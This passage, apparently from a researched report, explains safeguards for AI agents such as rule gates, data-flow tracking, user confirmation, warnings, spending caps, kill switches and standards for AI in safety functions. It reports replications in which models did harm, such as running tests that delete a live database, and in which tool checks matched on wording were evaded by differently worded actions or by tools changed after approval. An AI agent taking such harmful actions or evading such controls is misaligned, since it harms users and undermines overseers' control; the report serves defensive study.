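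Other systems of this kind also block most of the actions they should. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule system AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents. But agents may not complete their tasks after an action is blocked. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, and the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative within the steps allowed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that discusses this work, reports that agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

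The airline gates probably did better because the forbidden change was often the only error in the outcome. For other work, a company needs to send blocked requests elsewhere, usually to a person, and have enough people to handle them.

A gate that applies its rules consistently can also repeat the same mistake every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule system for agents' tools, warns that consistent rules are not necessarily correct or complete. It recommends testing them on situations written by someone other than the rules' author.

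### How defences did in rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also tested defences in their ROGUE-AI replications of real incidents. Most of these defences came from the original reports or from fixes by the companies involved. For some replications, the researchers also adapted the hazard to see whether the defence still worked. Adding up the five models gives these results:

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after adaptation |
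|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide whether an action may pass the data on. Agents could finish most tasks with this tracking in place. The checks on tools were weaker mainly where they matched the wording or form of an action, because an action with a different wording or form can do the same harm. A limit on money leaving an account avoids this weakness because it measures the action's effect.

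User confirmation would work less well in an office than it did in the tests shown in the table, because the user in those tests was a program that never tired and approved only what the task had asked for. A person who had to approve 400 payments an hour would have nine seconds for each. Even with a perfect user, confirmation lowered the completion rate. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) in runs without a defence.

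In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. When the approval applied to any tool with that name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs. When it applied only to the exact description the user had seen, and the software checked the description at every use, no harm occurred in 16 runs. A payment approval should therefore lapse if anyone changes the account number.

Warnings can also reduce harm. On replications where a model had usually done harm, the researchers added a note after each tool's output that identified the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. Without the note, the five models did harm in 85% to 98% of runs. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 runs and the other four in at most 62%. The note was much less effective when it left out the consequence. When the user's rule was repeated, models still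 did harm in 67% to 80% of runs.

ISO ranks warnings last among safety measures, and these results support that ranking. The same note nearly eliminated harm by one model, but another model still did harm in most runs. Whoever writes a warning also has to know about the hazard, and someone who knows that the tests delete the live database can usually give the tests a separate database.

### What does not carry over from machines

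Machine designers start by listing hazards, which is difficult when the job is open-ended. In 2021 ISO published guidance on machine learning in machinery, concluding that the ordinary method of assessing a machine can fully address the risks of AI that stays within limits set by the manufacturer. The guidance does not cover AI designed to act beyond specified limits, or AI in safety systems.

ISO's example is a driverless factory truck that chooses its own route. The designer cannot list every route, but can fix the area and the maximum speed, identify collision as the main hazard and fit sensors that slow or stop the truck near people. An agent that can only submit payments is much like this truck, but an assistant with email, a web browser and a command line can cause many kinds of harm. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list the possible failures of such agents in advance.

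A company can make an agent more like the truck by giving it less access. It can also limit the harm an agent can do without having to foresee the cause. A cap on the money leaving an account limits losses whether the cause is a new invoice layout, a forged instruction or something nobody has thought of. The cap doesn't prevent leaks of customer records, which need a separate limit.

The second difficulty is that agents have no accepted failure rate, so nobody can assign them a performance level. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, checking, among other things, whether they behave the same way each time and still work when a tool fails. Reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although the models had become more capable. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but nobody can convert them into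 dangerous failures per hour. Aviation, by contrast, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Testing alone is unlikely to fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the minimum for performance level *d*, testers need about three million hours without such a failure. A company could reach that total by running 1,000 copies of an agent for 125 days, but all of them would be handling the same four months of work. The supplier might also replace the model before the test ended, which would restart the count. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) treats graded certification like that of aircraft and cars as something the field still has to develop.

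Such claims are easier to support for the interlock than for the agent, because the interlock can be small, conventional software. Khan proved mathematically that a model of SoundGate's core obeys its rules, then compared the actual code with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. Nobody can yet produce comparable evidence for an agent.

The third difficulty is that cutting the power can stop a robot, but stopping a software agent does not recall an email it has already sent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes proposals for graded responses, which begin by slowing an agent's use of tools, then cut it off from sensitive resources and end with a kill switch from which it cannot recover. It also cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which argue that being able to stop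 an agent is not enough without a way to reverse its actions.

Some actions can be undone, such as editing a file that has a backup, and others can be delayed, such as paying a supplier. Publishing a password cannot be undone, so the protection has to come earlier, either by requiring approval or by never giving the agent the password.

When harm can't be reversed, compensation may be the only remedy. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company providing an agent set money aside and pay users automatically if the agent breaks a stated rule, such as a cap on payments. The proposed system detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agent's software kept more structured records of what users had authorised. It wrongly reported violations about 7% of the time. Such a scheme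 gives the provider a financial reason to prevent harm, which partly replaces the threat of dismissal that deters employees.

### What standards let AI do in a safety function

AI could also be part of the safeguard. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can work inside a safety function, for instance by recognising a person in a camera image. A conventional safety function can guard a machine that AI controls. Engineers can use AI to help design a safety function.

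The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. The report's successor, TS 22440, will turn that guidance into requirements for the same three uses and expand the third to include checking safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body DIN. The British standards body, BSI, expects TS 22440 to apply to all types of AI and to consider how security threats affect safety. ISO and IEC planned to publish it in 2026. The ISO/IEC entry for its third part, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, lists a committee draft of worked examples, on which comments closed in April 2026.

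In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) considers it questionable whether anyone could trust AI enough to let it replace a conventional safety system. The IET expects many applications to need a layer of fixed rules that keeps the AI within safe limits. It is more open to AI where a wrong decision would do little harm, as on a machine behind a guard, or where AI can detect a danger that nothing else could.

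IET also warns that AI may place more demands on an existing safety system. Suppose a gate misses one wrong payment in 1,000. If human clerks submit two wrong payments a month, one gets through about every 42 years. If agents submit 50 a month, one gets through about every 20 months, even though the gate's miss rate is unchanged.

A robot safety system from Shanghai combines the first and third uses. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the machine safety standard ISO 13849 during design and drafts a rule for how far people must be from the robot, and engineers check the rule. While the robot is running, a smaller AI model locates people in camera images, and fixed code stops the robot if anyone is too close. The language model is not used at this stage.

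Two computers do this in parallel, so one can keep protecting people if the other breaks down. The researchers present their prototype as a step towards performance level *d*, not as a certified product. If both computers run the same image model, though, both will miss any person the model fails to recognise.

These standards cover physical safety and do not apply to a payments office, but the office can divide the work in the same way. A language model could study past payments and propose limits for each supplier. A person would check the limits, and conventional code would enforce them. An AI model could also look for suspicious payments during the holding period, provided it could only extend the hold. Its mistakes would then delay some payments but could not release any early.
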